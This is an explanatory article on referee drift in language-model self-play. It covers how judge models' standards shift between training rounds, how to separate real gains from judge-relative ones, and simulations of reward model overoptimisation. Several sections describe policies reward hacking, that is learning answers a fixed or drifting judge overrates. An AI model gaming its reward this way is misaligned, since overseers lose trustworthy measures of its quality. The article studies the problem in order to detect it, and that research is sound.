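# Referee drift in language-model self-play, and how to tell real gains from judge-relative ones

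## How a judge's standards can move during self-play

In self-play, a model learns from games, tasks or answers that it produces itself, with little or no human-written material. The method first succeeded in board games, where the rules determine the winner. Language models now learn in a similar way on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer against a key or run the code.

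Open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay, a video script or a piece of advice, have no answer key. The training signal has to come from a *judge*, a model or person that scores answers or picks the better of two. The model being trained, which writes the answers, is the *policy*. The judge is usually a language model too, and often it is the same model as the policy, given different instructions.

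This arrangement makes progress hard to measure, because the score depends on the judge as well as on the answers. Suppose the average mark for essays climbs from 3.1 to 4.0 out of 5 over three rounds of training. The essays may be better, the judge may have become more lenient, or both. *Referee drift* is a change between rounds in how the judge scores the same answers, for better or worse. *PromptOps* (2026), a study of how to maintain judges' instructions, uses the similar term "judge drift" for a fixed judge that agrees less with human evaluators because the incoming cases have changed. This is not referee drift, because such a judge would still give an old answer its old mark.

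### One round of the loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues built an early version of the loop that later studies use as a test case. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and first trained it on a few thousand human-written examples of following instructions and on 1,630 examples of judging answers.

A *round* is one cycle of generating answers, judging them and retraining. In this version, a separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human examples. Suppose one prompt asks for a short essay about moving to a new city. The policy writes four different essays, then scores each one under instructions that allow up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because its scores vary between readings, it scores each essay three times, and the training program averages the results. The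 program pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring essays, or discards them if their scores tie. It then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy's weights to make the winner of each pair more probable relative to the loser. The updated policy writes and judges the answers in the next round. Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

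This training uses only the order of the marks within a prompt. If the judge began adding half a point to every essay, it would select the same pairs as before, at least until marks began to pile up at the ceiling of five. The reported average would rise by half a point, but the policy would learn the same thing. If the judge instead began to prefer ornate essays to plain ones, training could push the policy toward ornate writing even if the average stayed the same.

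Newer loops also let a model invent the tasks. In Chu, Jeon and colleagues' *J-Zero* (2026), a "Challenger" earns reward for tasks on which the judge gives low scores to the "Solver", the policy that answers them. Because the tasks change between rounds, the Solver's score may stay flat even if it is making real progress on harder tasks.

### Four ways the judge changes

A judge's standards can move most directly through *shared weights*. When one model both writes and judges the answers, every update to the policy also updates the judge, whether or not anyone intended that. Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to change because they regarded a frozen judge as a bottleneck, and they hoped that a model that got better at writing answers would also get better at assessing them.

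Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, worked out when training a model to write better answers also makes it a better judge. Each training step moves the weights a small distance η against the gradient g_answer, the direction in which the error on the answers grows fastest. If g_judge is the corresponding gradient for judging errors, one step changes the judging error by −η⟨g_judge, g_answer⟩, to a first approximation. This inner product is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way, so if better writing and better judging require similar changes to the weights, a step that improves one also improves the other. If wrong verdicts have corrupted the training pairs badly enough that the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the step makes the judge worse, and the worse judge then labels the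 next round's pairs. The argument covers only a single step, and Zhu and colleagues leave a proof of collapse over many rounds to future work.

They did, however, isolate the effect in an experiment. Two runs start from the same model and share the same first update, including the same deliberately corrupted labels. After that, one run uses the current model as judge, while the other keeps a copy of the original model as judge and continues training the policy on fresh answers. Any later gap between the runs comes from letting the judge change, and the gap was large when the labels were poor.

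The second route is *retraining on fresh comparisons*. A judge trained on an early policy's answers is least reliable on the kinds of answers the policy is moving towards. The usual remedy is to retrain the judge in rounds. In each round, the latest policy writes pairs of answers, a labeller marks the better of each pair, and a new reward model (a judge that outputs a number) is trained on the labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies this remedy for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a simulation in which a much larger reward model stands in for the human labeller. Developers have to decide whether to drop the old comparisons, keep all of them, or keep a sample. If they drop them, nothing in the new judge's training data keeps its marks on older answers from changing.

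Chu and colleagues retrain their judge without any labeller, using pairs of answers that they rank by how each was produced. The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. An answer that the models assemble from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above one the Solver writes in a single attempt. This keeps the judge's own verdicts out of its training data, which is an advantage over taking the judge's favourite as the winner. But these rankings are only assumed to hold on average. An assembled essay can easily be more disjointed than one written straight through, and the judge would then learn from a wrong label. Their judge also begins each round with the previous round's weights, so errors it has learned can carry over, whereas Wolf and colleagues start each reward model afresh.

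Third, someone can edit the prompt or the rubric, the list of criteria from which the judge awards points. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this on purpose while training models to write video scripts. Once every script in a batch gets full marks on a criterion, that criterion contributes nothing to training because it no longer distinguishes the scripts. A second model then replaces it with a criterion about a remaining difference, such as a flaw that some of the scripts still have, and the judge scores the same scripts again. The maximum score stays the same, but the requirements for reaching it change. Suppose a script has 8 points out of 10, two of them from a criterion that every script now satisfies. If the second model replaces that criterion with one the script fails, the score drops to 6 even though the script is the same. For this reason, the final evaluation in *RARE*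 uses twelve fixed criteria.

Edits like these show why checking that the judge's weights are frozen is not enough. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a frozen grader applies the criteria, but the policy learns to write them and another frozen model screens them, so the standard can still change. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having a frozen copy of the initial model both write and apply the rubrics.

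A judge's prompt can change without anyone editing it, as the conversation it contains grows. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one instance of a model revise college application essays and a second instance mark them, with no retraining. The marking instance saw earlier drafts and its own earlier feedback. An otherwise identical judge that saw one essay at a time gave marks much closer to those of human raters, so the conversation history had shifted the judge's standard.

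Finally, a judge's standards can move because its provider changes the model. Many judges are commercial models that developers access through an API. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four snapshots released under the single name "chat-latest" between May 5 and August 6, 2026, and recommends a specifically named model for production use. A self-play loop that used "chat-latest" as its judge throughout that period would have had several different judges. Naming an exact version helps for a while, but providers also withdraw old versions. Google Cloud's *model versions* page gives retirement dates for its models, after which requests typically return an error. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the problem this creates for companies that monitor a product with such a judge. When the score falls, they cannot tell from the score whether the product has got worse or the provider has changed the judge.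 Developers of a self-play loop have the same problem when the score rises, and they have less reason to be suspicious of a rise.

### What moves when a judge moves

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" and note that a new judge may be more capable, differently biased, or weak on a different part of the test. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of movement. They model a judge as rating an answer on several criteria, weighting those ratings, adding a constant, and converting the total into a mark.

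A change in the constant is a change of *severity*, which is how strictly the judge marks all answers. Every mark moves up or down together, so the order of the answers stays the same. A change in the weights can reorder them. If the judge now gives more weight to originality than to evidence, some answers will rank above others that used to beat them, and rescaling the old marks cannot reproduce the new order. The conversion into marks can also flatten, so that good and bad answers receive nearly the same number and the judge loses *discrimination*, its ability to separate them. In a self-play loop, a change of severity mostly distorts the reported progress. The other two changes affect what the policy learns, because new weights alter which answers win and a loss of discrimination leaves the winner to chance.

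### Three causes of a misleading score

Referee drift is only one of the reasons why a rising score can mislead, and the remedies differ.

In the simplest case, the judge has become more lenient. An essay that scored 3 in the first round would now score 4, and this accounts for some or all of the rise in the average score.

The policy can also find answers that a fixed judge overrates, which is usually called reward hacking. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this on school mathematics, where a hidden answer key could reveal the judge's errors. Zhou froze the original judge and found that its *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers it accepts, was much higher on the policy's answers after self-play than before, because the wrong answers had become more plausible. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports the same pattern of growing acceptance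 while accuracy on held-out problems stays flat or falls. A rising false-positive rate on each round's new answers therefore does not prove referee drift. To show that the judge has changed, one has to test it again on old answers.

Zhou's other main measure is the *judge–truth gap*, the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. If a judge accepts 80 answers in 100 and 50 are correct, the gap is 30 percentage points. This shows that the judge is too generous overall, but not whether the cause is drift or reward hacking. In a loop with shared weights, both may well contribute.

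A gain can also be *real on the loop's own tasks and absent elsewhere*. Yuan and colleagues' model improved on most kinds of instruction, as measured by an outside model, but not on mathematics or logical reasoning. The mistake here is reading a score for one kind of task as a score for general ability, which can happen even with a perfect judge.

A *real gain* is an improvement, possibly a narrow one, by a standard that the loop neither trains nor influences. A *judge-relative gain* is a rise in the loop's own score that such an outside standard does not confirm.

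A judge can improve as its standards move. Yuan and colleagues found that their model's verdicts agreed more closely with human rankings as training went on, and Wolf and colleagues' retrained reward models came closer to the standard they were meant to imitate. In Zhang and Yang's tests, two of three replacement judges were better than their predecessors at telling sound research proposals from flawed ones, though the third had nearly lost the ability. Chu and colleagues argue for letting the judge change, because a policy can learn from a frozen judge only the distinctions that judge already draws, and has nothing more to learn from it after mastering them. A judge that grows more demanding can also hide a real gain by giving better essays the same marks as before. Drift alone shows that scores from different rounds are not comparable, but determining whether the policy improved requires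 evidence from outside the self-play loop.

### Standards outside the loop

Researchers draw that evidence from four main sources, and later sections cover the formulas and experiments. A *frozen reference judge* is one fixed version of a judge that scores the policies from every round. Unlike a frozen judge inside the loop, such as Kwan and colleagues', it is not used to train the policy. An *anchor set* is a fixed set of answers, usually with fixed human labels, that each new judge scores again. Because the answers stay the same, any change in their marks must come from the judge, or from chance if its marks vary between readings. A *fixed comparison pool* is a set of opponents or baseline answers that stays the same for every round. Yuan and colleagues, for example, compared each version of their model with the same answers from GPT-4 Turbo. A *held-out human panel* is a group of people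 who rate answers only for evaluation, like the 23 annotators Pan and colleagues hired to grade essays without seeing the conversation that had produced them.

Researchers can also test a judge on mathematics or code, where answers can be checked. They run the judge-scored loop with the answer key hidden from both policy and judge, then use the key to count how many of the accepted answers were right. Essays have no such key, so findings about a judge on arithmetic apply to prose only by analogy.

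## What a moving judge's score can and cannot show

Let π₀ be the policy before self-play begins and πₜ the policy after round t. Let Jₜ(π) be the average score that round t's judge gives a policy's answers on a fixed list of prompts. A self-play loop usually records only J₀(π₀), J₁(π₁), J₂(π₂), …, so each policy is scored only by its own round's judge. If the scores rise, we need at least one score that the loop does not produce, such as the new judge's score for the old policy's answers, to separate the policy's contribution from the judge's.

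### The judge-by-policy grid

Suppose the developers of a five-round loop have kept the first judge and the first policy. They can then score the first and final policies with both the first and final judges. In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Old policy, π₀ | New policy, π₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge, J₀ | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| New judge, J₅ | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The loop reports a rise from 0.50 to 0.74, or +0.24. One way to split this into a policy part and a judge part is to change the policy first and then the judge:

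J₅(π₅) − J₀(π₀) = [J₀(π₅) − J₀(π₀)] + [J₅(π₅) − J₀(π₅)] = 0.08 + 0.16

Here the policy accounts for 0.08, a third of the rise. Changing the judge first gives a different answer:

J₅(π₅) − J₀(π₀) = [J₅(π₅) − J₅(π₀)] + [J₅(π₀) − J₀(π₀)] = 0.12 + 0.12

Now the policy accounts for half. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the change of judge raised the old policy's score by 0.12 and the new policy's by 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is extra leniency toward the new policy's answers, and it is counted toward whichever of the two, policy or judge, changes second. Averaging the two splits gives 0.10 for the policy and 0.14 for the judge, but reporting all three parts is more informative: 0.08 for the policy by the old standard, 0.12 for leniency toward everything, and 0.04 for the extra leniency. In self-play the last number deserves attention because it may mean that the judge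 has come to favour whatever the policy has learned to write.

The loop records only the diagonal of the grid, where each policy is scored by the judge from the same round. After five rounds, that is six of 36 cells, counting the starting judge and policy. Many different grids share the same diagonal. If J₀(π₅) were 0.50 and J₅(π₀) were 0.74, neither judge would score π₅ higher than π₀. If those two numbers were swapped, both judges would score π₅ higher by 0.24, and the whole gain would come from the policy. J₀(π₅) could even be 0.40, which would mean the policy had got worse by the original standard. Running more rounds does not help, because each new policy is scored only by a new judge.

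Of the two missing cells, J₅(π₀) is easier to fill. It requires only that someone saved the old answers, so developers can still obtain it after a provider has withdrawn the old judge, whereas J₀(π₅) requires that judge. For either cell, both policies must answer the same prompts, even if the loop invents new tasks each round.

### Is the extra leniency deserved?

When one model both writes and judges, the diagonal is a series of self-assessments. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues studied a similar diagonal in *Play Favorites* (2025), with nine different models in place of successive rounds. Each model answered 596 prompts and judged the answers of all nine, and three trained human raters scored every answer. Leaving aside terms for the scoring criteria and for models from the same family, their regression is:

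judge's score = δ + β × (human score) + γ × (1 if the answer is the judge's own, 0 otherwise)

In this model, δ is the judge's leniency toward all answers, β is how strongly its scores respond to quality, and γ is the bonus it gives its own answers. In the illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and δ is zero, so an answer that humans rate at 0.5 gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did. This bonus is easy to misread without the human scores. If the judge's own answers are worse than the others, the difference in quality partly hides the bonus in the average scores. If its answers are better, the bonus looks larger than it is. In the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers while Llama 3 8B underrated its own, so we can't assume that judges always favor themselves.

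*Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes a simpler correction, subtracting a trusted score from the score the judge gives its own answers. With absolute marks, however, the difference would include any leniency the judge shows toward all answers. The regression avoids this by giving general leniency a separate term.

The regression suggests two explanations for the 0.04 in the grid. The new judge may give its own model's style a bonus (a larger γ), or it may respond more strongly to quality (a larger β). A judge that spreads good and bad answers 1.5 times as far apart would turn the old judge's +0.08 into +0.12 without favouritism. Outside scores for individual answers can help decide between the two. Greater sensitivity is more likely if the new judge also spreads the old policy's good and bad answers 1.5 times as far apart, and favouritism becomes more plausible if it does not.

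### What scoring with one judge version leaves in place

Each row of the grid scores both policies with the same version of the judge, so drift does not affect comparisons within a row. The measured gain still depends on which row is chosen, and in the example it is either 0.08 or 0.12.

Some evidence favors the newer judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers, using answers from older, weaker models for some judges and from newer, stronger models for others. On competition mathematics, every judge trained on the older answers was less accurate on the newer ones. Judges trained on the newer answers handled the older ones comparatively well. By analogy, J₀ may be a poor guide to π₅, since it was never trained on π₅'s answers. But the judges in the study were trained on verified labels. A self-play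 judge that learns from its own verdicts, or from guesses about which answer ought to be better, may become more familiar with the new answers without getting better at assessing them.

A newer commercial or open-weight release is not automatically a better judge either. Yang and colleagues ran 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions or sizes of judge models and found only two reliable gains in accuracy, both from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models on judging whether search results are relevant, also found no consistent improvement with newer versions. On one dataset, Gemini Flash peaked at version 3.6 and declined in the next two. Without trusted labels, it is safest to report both rows. If both rise, at least the direction of the gain does not depend on the choice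 of version.

Both rows can still be wrong, because a fixed judge keeps its blind spots. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a system can get worse in every round while its score under one unchanging standard goes up. Their standard is a test that counts only answers that arrive within a time limit. In an example with ten tasks, the initial program solves all ten, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each of five updates then makes one slow solution fast enough and breaks another. The measured score rises from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve without a time limit falls from 10 to 5. A rule that accepts every measured improvement would have accepted all five updates.

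The example is contrived and shows only that this can happen, not that it happens often. But it can happen without drift or any attempt to deceive the judge. The same could happen with essays if a judge based its score only on the first page and the policy learned to neglect the rest. Freezing the judge would preserve the error. Moser and colleagues address the time limit by occasionally retesting with a longer one, which reveals the lost solutions. For essays, the equivalent is to have someone occasionally assess the whole text.

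### Severity and discrimination

An average score also doesn't show whether a judge has changed in severity or in discrimination, its ability to tell good answers from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and decisions, offers a way to separate the two. It models a judge as forming an impression of each answer and accepting the answer if the impression is favourable enough. Good answers tend to make better impressions than bad ones, but some bad answers make better impressions than some good ones.

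The discrimination of the judge, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad answers, in units of their spread. Its severity, written c, is the position of the acceptance threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Let H be the share of good answers that the judge accepts and F the share of bad ones, which is its false-positive rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve:

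d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher c means a stricter judge. Suppose 50 per cent of the old policy's answers are good and 70 per cent of the new policy's are. Three hypothetical judges would score the two policies as follows.

| Judge | Accepts of good answers | Accepts of bad answers | d′ | c | Old policy's pass rate | New policy's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 42.5% | 53.1% |
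| More lenient | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Less discriminating | 50% | 31% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40.5% | 44.3% |

Replacing the original judge with the lenient one would raise the pass rate by 15 points even if the policy stayed the same. Yet the lenient judge distinguishes the policies just as well, scoring the new one 10.6 points above the old, as the original judge does. The less discriminating judge does more harm. If it replaced the original while the policy improved, the measured pass rate would rise only from 42.5 to 44.3 per cent, and the developers might conclude that five rounds of training had achieved almost nothing.

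A pure change of severity moves the threshold and not the impressions, so individual answers keep their order. For whole policies, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why the order usually survives as well. If x is the share of a policy's answers that are good, its pass rate is y = Hx + F(1 − x). The difference between two policies is therefore:

Δy = (H − F) × Δx

As long as the judge accepts good answers more often than bad ones, H − F is positive and the better policy gets the higher pass rate, given enough answers. The original judge has H − F = 0.53, so a real difference of 20 points appears as 10.6 points. The judge's severity can change the size of the measured difference, which nearly disappears if the judge accepts almost everything, but it cannot reverse the order of the policies.

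This holds only if H and F are the same for both policies, an assumption that Collot and colleagues state. Self-play can break it, as in Zhou's experiment, where the frozen original judge accepted a larger share of wrong answers after training. Suppose half of the new policy's answers are good, as before, but the original judge now accepts 26 per cent of the bad ones instead of 16. The pass rate rises from 42.5 to 47.5 per cent, and the new policy ranks higher even though it has not improved.

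The way an answer is presented can also change how strictly a judge treats it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations contained a planted error, and the reviews always included the evidence against it. They then added increasingly detailed accounts of how the recommending assistant had supposedly checked its work. The models still caught at least 99 per cent of the errors, but the most susceptible one went from rejecting 58 per cent of correct recommendations to 96 per cent. A policy that learned to describe its checking at length could therefore face a harsher standard than its predecessor from the same frozen judge. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar effect from attempts to bias models that were deciding whether texts came from an AI. The threshold shifted in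 all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, while d′ changed reliably in only three. The paper concludes that the threshold is a property of the model and its prompt together.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' marks correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but their average severity differed by as much as 219 points. Correlation ignores any constant that a judge adds to every mark, so developers who choose a judge by its correlation with humans will not notice differences in severity. Replacing one version of a model with the next moved the marks by up to 133 points, enough to make an unchanged group of students appear to have got much worse.

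In practice, replacing a judge rarely changes only its severity. When Zhang and Yang had successive model versions score the same research proposals, the newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. This was mostly a change in severity, yet the two versions disagreed on 37 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent. Much of that was random variation, but the disagreement was still 12 percentage points higher than when a single version scored the proposals twice. The newer Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could align its scores with the old ones. The newer Mistral gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals and it could still list their defects. Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the scores if only severity has changed, rescoring everything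 if the order has changed, and not using the new judge if its scores no longer separate the proposals.

### Judge error and the transfer gap

Even when a judge stays fixed, its scores can show a gain that does not appear on other measures. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) divides such a false gain into two parts. The paper studies robots and self-driving cars, where a simulator can supply the true score, but its definitions apply to any loop in which one version of the judge scores both policies.

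Their method compares three gains. The *reported gain* is the improvement according to the loop's judge, on the loop's own tasks. The *true gain on the loop's tasks* is the improvement on those same tasks by the true score. The *outside gain* is the improvement by the true score on tasks that the loop has never used. Then:

reported gain − outside gain = judge error + transfer gap

judge error = reported gain − true gain on the loop's tasks

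transfer gap = true gain on the loop's tasks − outside gain

For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, judge error is how much the judge–truth gap grows from the old policy to the new one on the loop's tasks. The transfer gap is how much of a real improvement fails to carry over to other tasks, and it does not depend on the judge.

In the grid, the new judge reports a gain of 0.12. Suppose the true gain is 0.07 on the loop's prompts and 0.02 on unfamiliar prompts. The reported gain then exceeds the true gain on unfamiliar prompts by 0.10, of which 0.05 is judge error and 0.05 is a transfer gap. A perfect judge would report 0.07, which removes the judge error but not the transfer gap, because the judge would still be measuring a real improvement on the wrong tasks. The +0.24 originally reported for the loop breaks down into 0.12 from drift, 0.05 from judge error, 0.05 of real gain that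 does not transfer, and 0.02 that does.

Either part can also be negative. If the judge scores the new policy's answers too low, the judge error is negative and could cancel a positive transfer gap, making the reported gain match the outside gain by chance. Comparing the loop's score with an outside test gives only the sum of the two parts. Separating them also requires true scores on the loop's own tasks.

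Huang and colleagues prove that no rule for accepting new policies can detect the transfer gap if it uses only the policies' behaviour on the loop's tasks. Two situations can give the rule the same information about that behaviour, even though the new policy is better on every outside task in the first and worse on every outside task in the second. The rule must then accept the new policy with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore rejects a better policy with probability 1 − p in the first situation and accepts a worse one with probability p in the second. These error rates add up to one, as they would for a coin toss, however accurate the judge is.

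The proof assumes nothing about how the loop's tasks relate to the outside ones, and in practice they are often related. If both are drawn at random from the same source, the transfer gap disappears apart from chance, and making the judge more accurate is the right priority. It is a poor priority when the outside tasks differ. In Huang and colleagues' driving experiments, even a judge with no error on the loop's own data would have approved policies that did worse in an unfamiliar city. For a writing model, new prompts from the same generator would test whether the improvement extends beyond the training prompts, but not whether a model that has practised on short essays has become better at writing reports or letters.

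## Simulations in which true quality is known

The example grid used invented numbers because nobody can measure an essay's true quality precisely. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true standard in advance, either by writing a formula for quality or by choosing one large model as the standard, and hides it from the policy. The researcher can then measure drift and progress separately.

### A world of 4,096 answers

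Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, used a problem small enough for a computer to list every possible answer. Each answer is a string of four symbols from a vocabulary of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 strings. Each string y has a fixed true quality, q*(y).

The policy is a small neural network that gives each string y a probability, π(y), and the judge is a second small network that gives each string a score. Sarr first trained the judge until its scores partly agreed with q*, then repeatedly updated the policy toward strings the judge scored highly and the judge on the strings the policy then produced. In the baseline version, the judge never sees q* during these updates.

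With so few strings, it is possible to calculate four quantities exactly after each round:

- *True quality* is the average q* of the policy's answers, Σ π(y) q*(y).
- *Perceived quality* is the average score that the current judge gives those answers, which is the loop's own score.
- *Judge alignment* is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and q*. It is 1 if the judge puts the strings in exactly the right order, and about 0 if its order has nothing to do with quality.
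- *Entropy* measures how varied the policy's answers are.

Sarr ran the baseline five times from different random starting points. True quality jumped in the first round and then barely moved, and in one run it stalled at a much lower level than in the others. Judge alignment fell, most steeply at the start. Entropy collapsed almost immediately, but perceived quality kept rising to the end. By the third round the policy was producing almost the same string every time, so most of the later rise in perceived quality must have come from changes in the judge.

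Sarr then tried several ways of updating the judge. The table gives the average results at the end of training, using the best setting found for each method.

| How the judge updates | True quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| After every policy update (baseline) | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Never (frozen judge) | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Once every ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Once every ten, plus corrections from some true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
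| Several judges, with their scores averaged | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| With periodic resets toward its starting state | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| With continuous correction toward q* (oracle) | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The oracle result shows that the policy could have produced much better strings, so a lack of room to improve does not explain why the baseline stopped.

Freezing the judge prevented drift completely, yet the policy ended up hardly better than in the baseline, which drift alone does not easily explain. A fixed judge also makes errors, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will learn them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves a version of this for models that retrain repeatedly on their own outputs after a fixed verifier has filtered them. If the verifier is biased, the model may improve at first, but it eventually converges to the verifier's standard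 of correctness. Making the verifier more selective changes how fast the model converges but not what it converges to.

Judge alignment is also an imperfect guide to what the policy will learn. The judge that updated once every ten steps ended up slightly less aligned than the frozen one, but its policy did much better. One likely reason is that alignment covers all 4,096 strings, most of which the policy rarely produces, whereas training depends on how the judge ranks the few strings the policy is choosing between.

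The averages can mislead because one baseline run went badly. Averaging several judges rescued that run but, according to Sarr, did not raise the level that the good runs reached. If the four good runs ended near 1.75, the bad one must have ended near 1.0, and rescuing it would be enough to lift the average from 1.59 to 1.75. The average of 1.91 with the slower judge is above that level, so it probably reflects a real improvement in the typical run, although it is the best result from three update schedules in a very small experiment.

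### Falling diversity as a warning sign

The entropy of a policy is

H = −Σ π(y) log₂ π(y)

If the policy is equally likely to produce any of the 4,096 strings, its entropy H is 12 bits. If it chooses evenly among eight strings, H is 3 bits, and if it always produces the same string, H is zero. Nobody can list every possible essay, so for essays developers usually estimate entropy from the policy's uncertainty about each next word.

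A steep fall in entropy is worrying for two reasons. First, a policy that has stopped producing alternatives gives the judge nothing better to reward. In a loop that trains on pairs, for instance, comparing four nearly identical essays is useless. Second, if the judge retrains on the policy's narrow set of answers, its scores for everything else can drift. Entropy is also easy to monitor, since it requires neither human ratings nor a second judge.

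But entropy also falls when training goes well, because a policy that has found good answers should produce them more often. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studied agents that earned extra reward for accurate predictions, found that low entropy alone gave several false alarms. In one run, entropy dropped to 0.04 just before performance jumped from 28 to 59 per cent. Combining entropy with a second signal detected all three held-out collapses, between 13 and 73 training steps in advance. The collapsed agents mostly repeated their previous action and made very few invalid moves, so a check for rule-breaking would have found nothing wrong.

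*Long-MDR* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long research tasks, diagnoses a collapse only if entropy keeps falling while the reward for the final outcome has levelled off. It then restarts training from the last version saved before the collapse, with a stronger incentive for variety and a lower learning rate.

In self-play, this rule works only if the reward comes from a trustworthy source. In Sarr's baseline, perceived quality never levelled off, so a developer who used it as the reward would have missed the collapse. With true quality as the reward, the developer could have used the same rule to detect the collapse within a few rounds. Falling entropy therefore can't replace an outside standard, though it is a good reason to check the policy against one.

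### A gold model in place of people

An older kind of simulation uses real language instead of strings of four symbols, with a large judge in place of human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure its true quality.

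The proxy's score rose throughout training, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called *overoptimisation*. The proxy was frozen, so this was reward hacking without referee drift.

Gao and colleagues found that a short formula fits the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score is:

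R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the policy has returned to its original gold score, and further training makes it worse than when it started. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could train against them for longer before its gold score fell.

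The formula also gives a prediction about retraining the judge. Suppose the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy trained on fresh gold labels for each. Every round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the rounds add up to:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of using k rounds instead of one is β d log k. Under this formula, each additional round adds less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

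This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for very large k, because it would imply unlimited improvement. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once each round covers too short a distance. They also noted that retraining does not change the α term. Part of the shortfall in that term comes from random error in the proxy's scores, because picking the highest-scoring answers favors those whose scores were too high by chance. They left multi-round experiments to later work.

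### Four rounds with fresh labels

Wolf and colleagues ran such experiments with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and judges with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they collected new gold labels on pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

Retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance with all three ways of handling the old comparisons. Keeping every comparison worked best. Some of that advantage may come from having more data, since a fourth-round judge is then trained on four times as many comparisons as a first-round judge. But judges trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also improved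 greatly on the first round, so fresh labels also matter.

They also tried combining the judges from different rounds, by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With the smaller judges, none of these was clearly better than using the newest judge alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both came close to the results from keeping all the data.

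The most reliable approach was to restart from the original policy each round and train it against the new judge. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, since the policy had already lost most of its variety by the time the judge improved. Starting from a blend of older and newer weights allowed steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs.

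For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds. This resembles the diminishing returns in Gao and colleagues' formula, but it is not a clean test of the formula because, in the best configuration, the policy restarts from the same point each round, so the distances do not accumulate.

The gap between the proxy's average score and the gold score narrowed with each round but did not close. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of the two scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. On this measure the gap shrank at first, then widened again as the policy moved further away, especially in the first round. The rescaling removes any difference in how harshly the judges score. The measure depends only on how often a judge gives each score, not on which answers receive it. Two judges could therefore have identical distributions and still disagree about which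 answers are good, so the gold score of the resulting policy is better evidence that the judges improved.

### When retraining helps and when it harms

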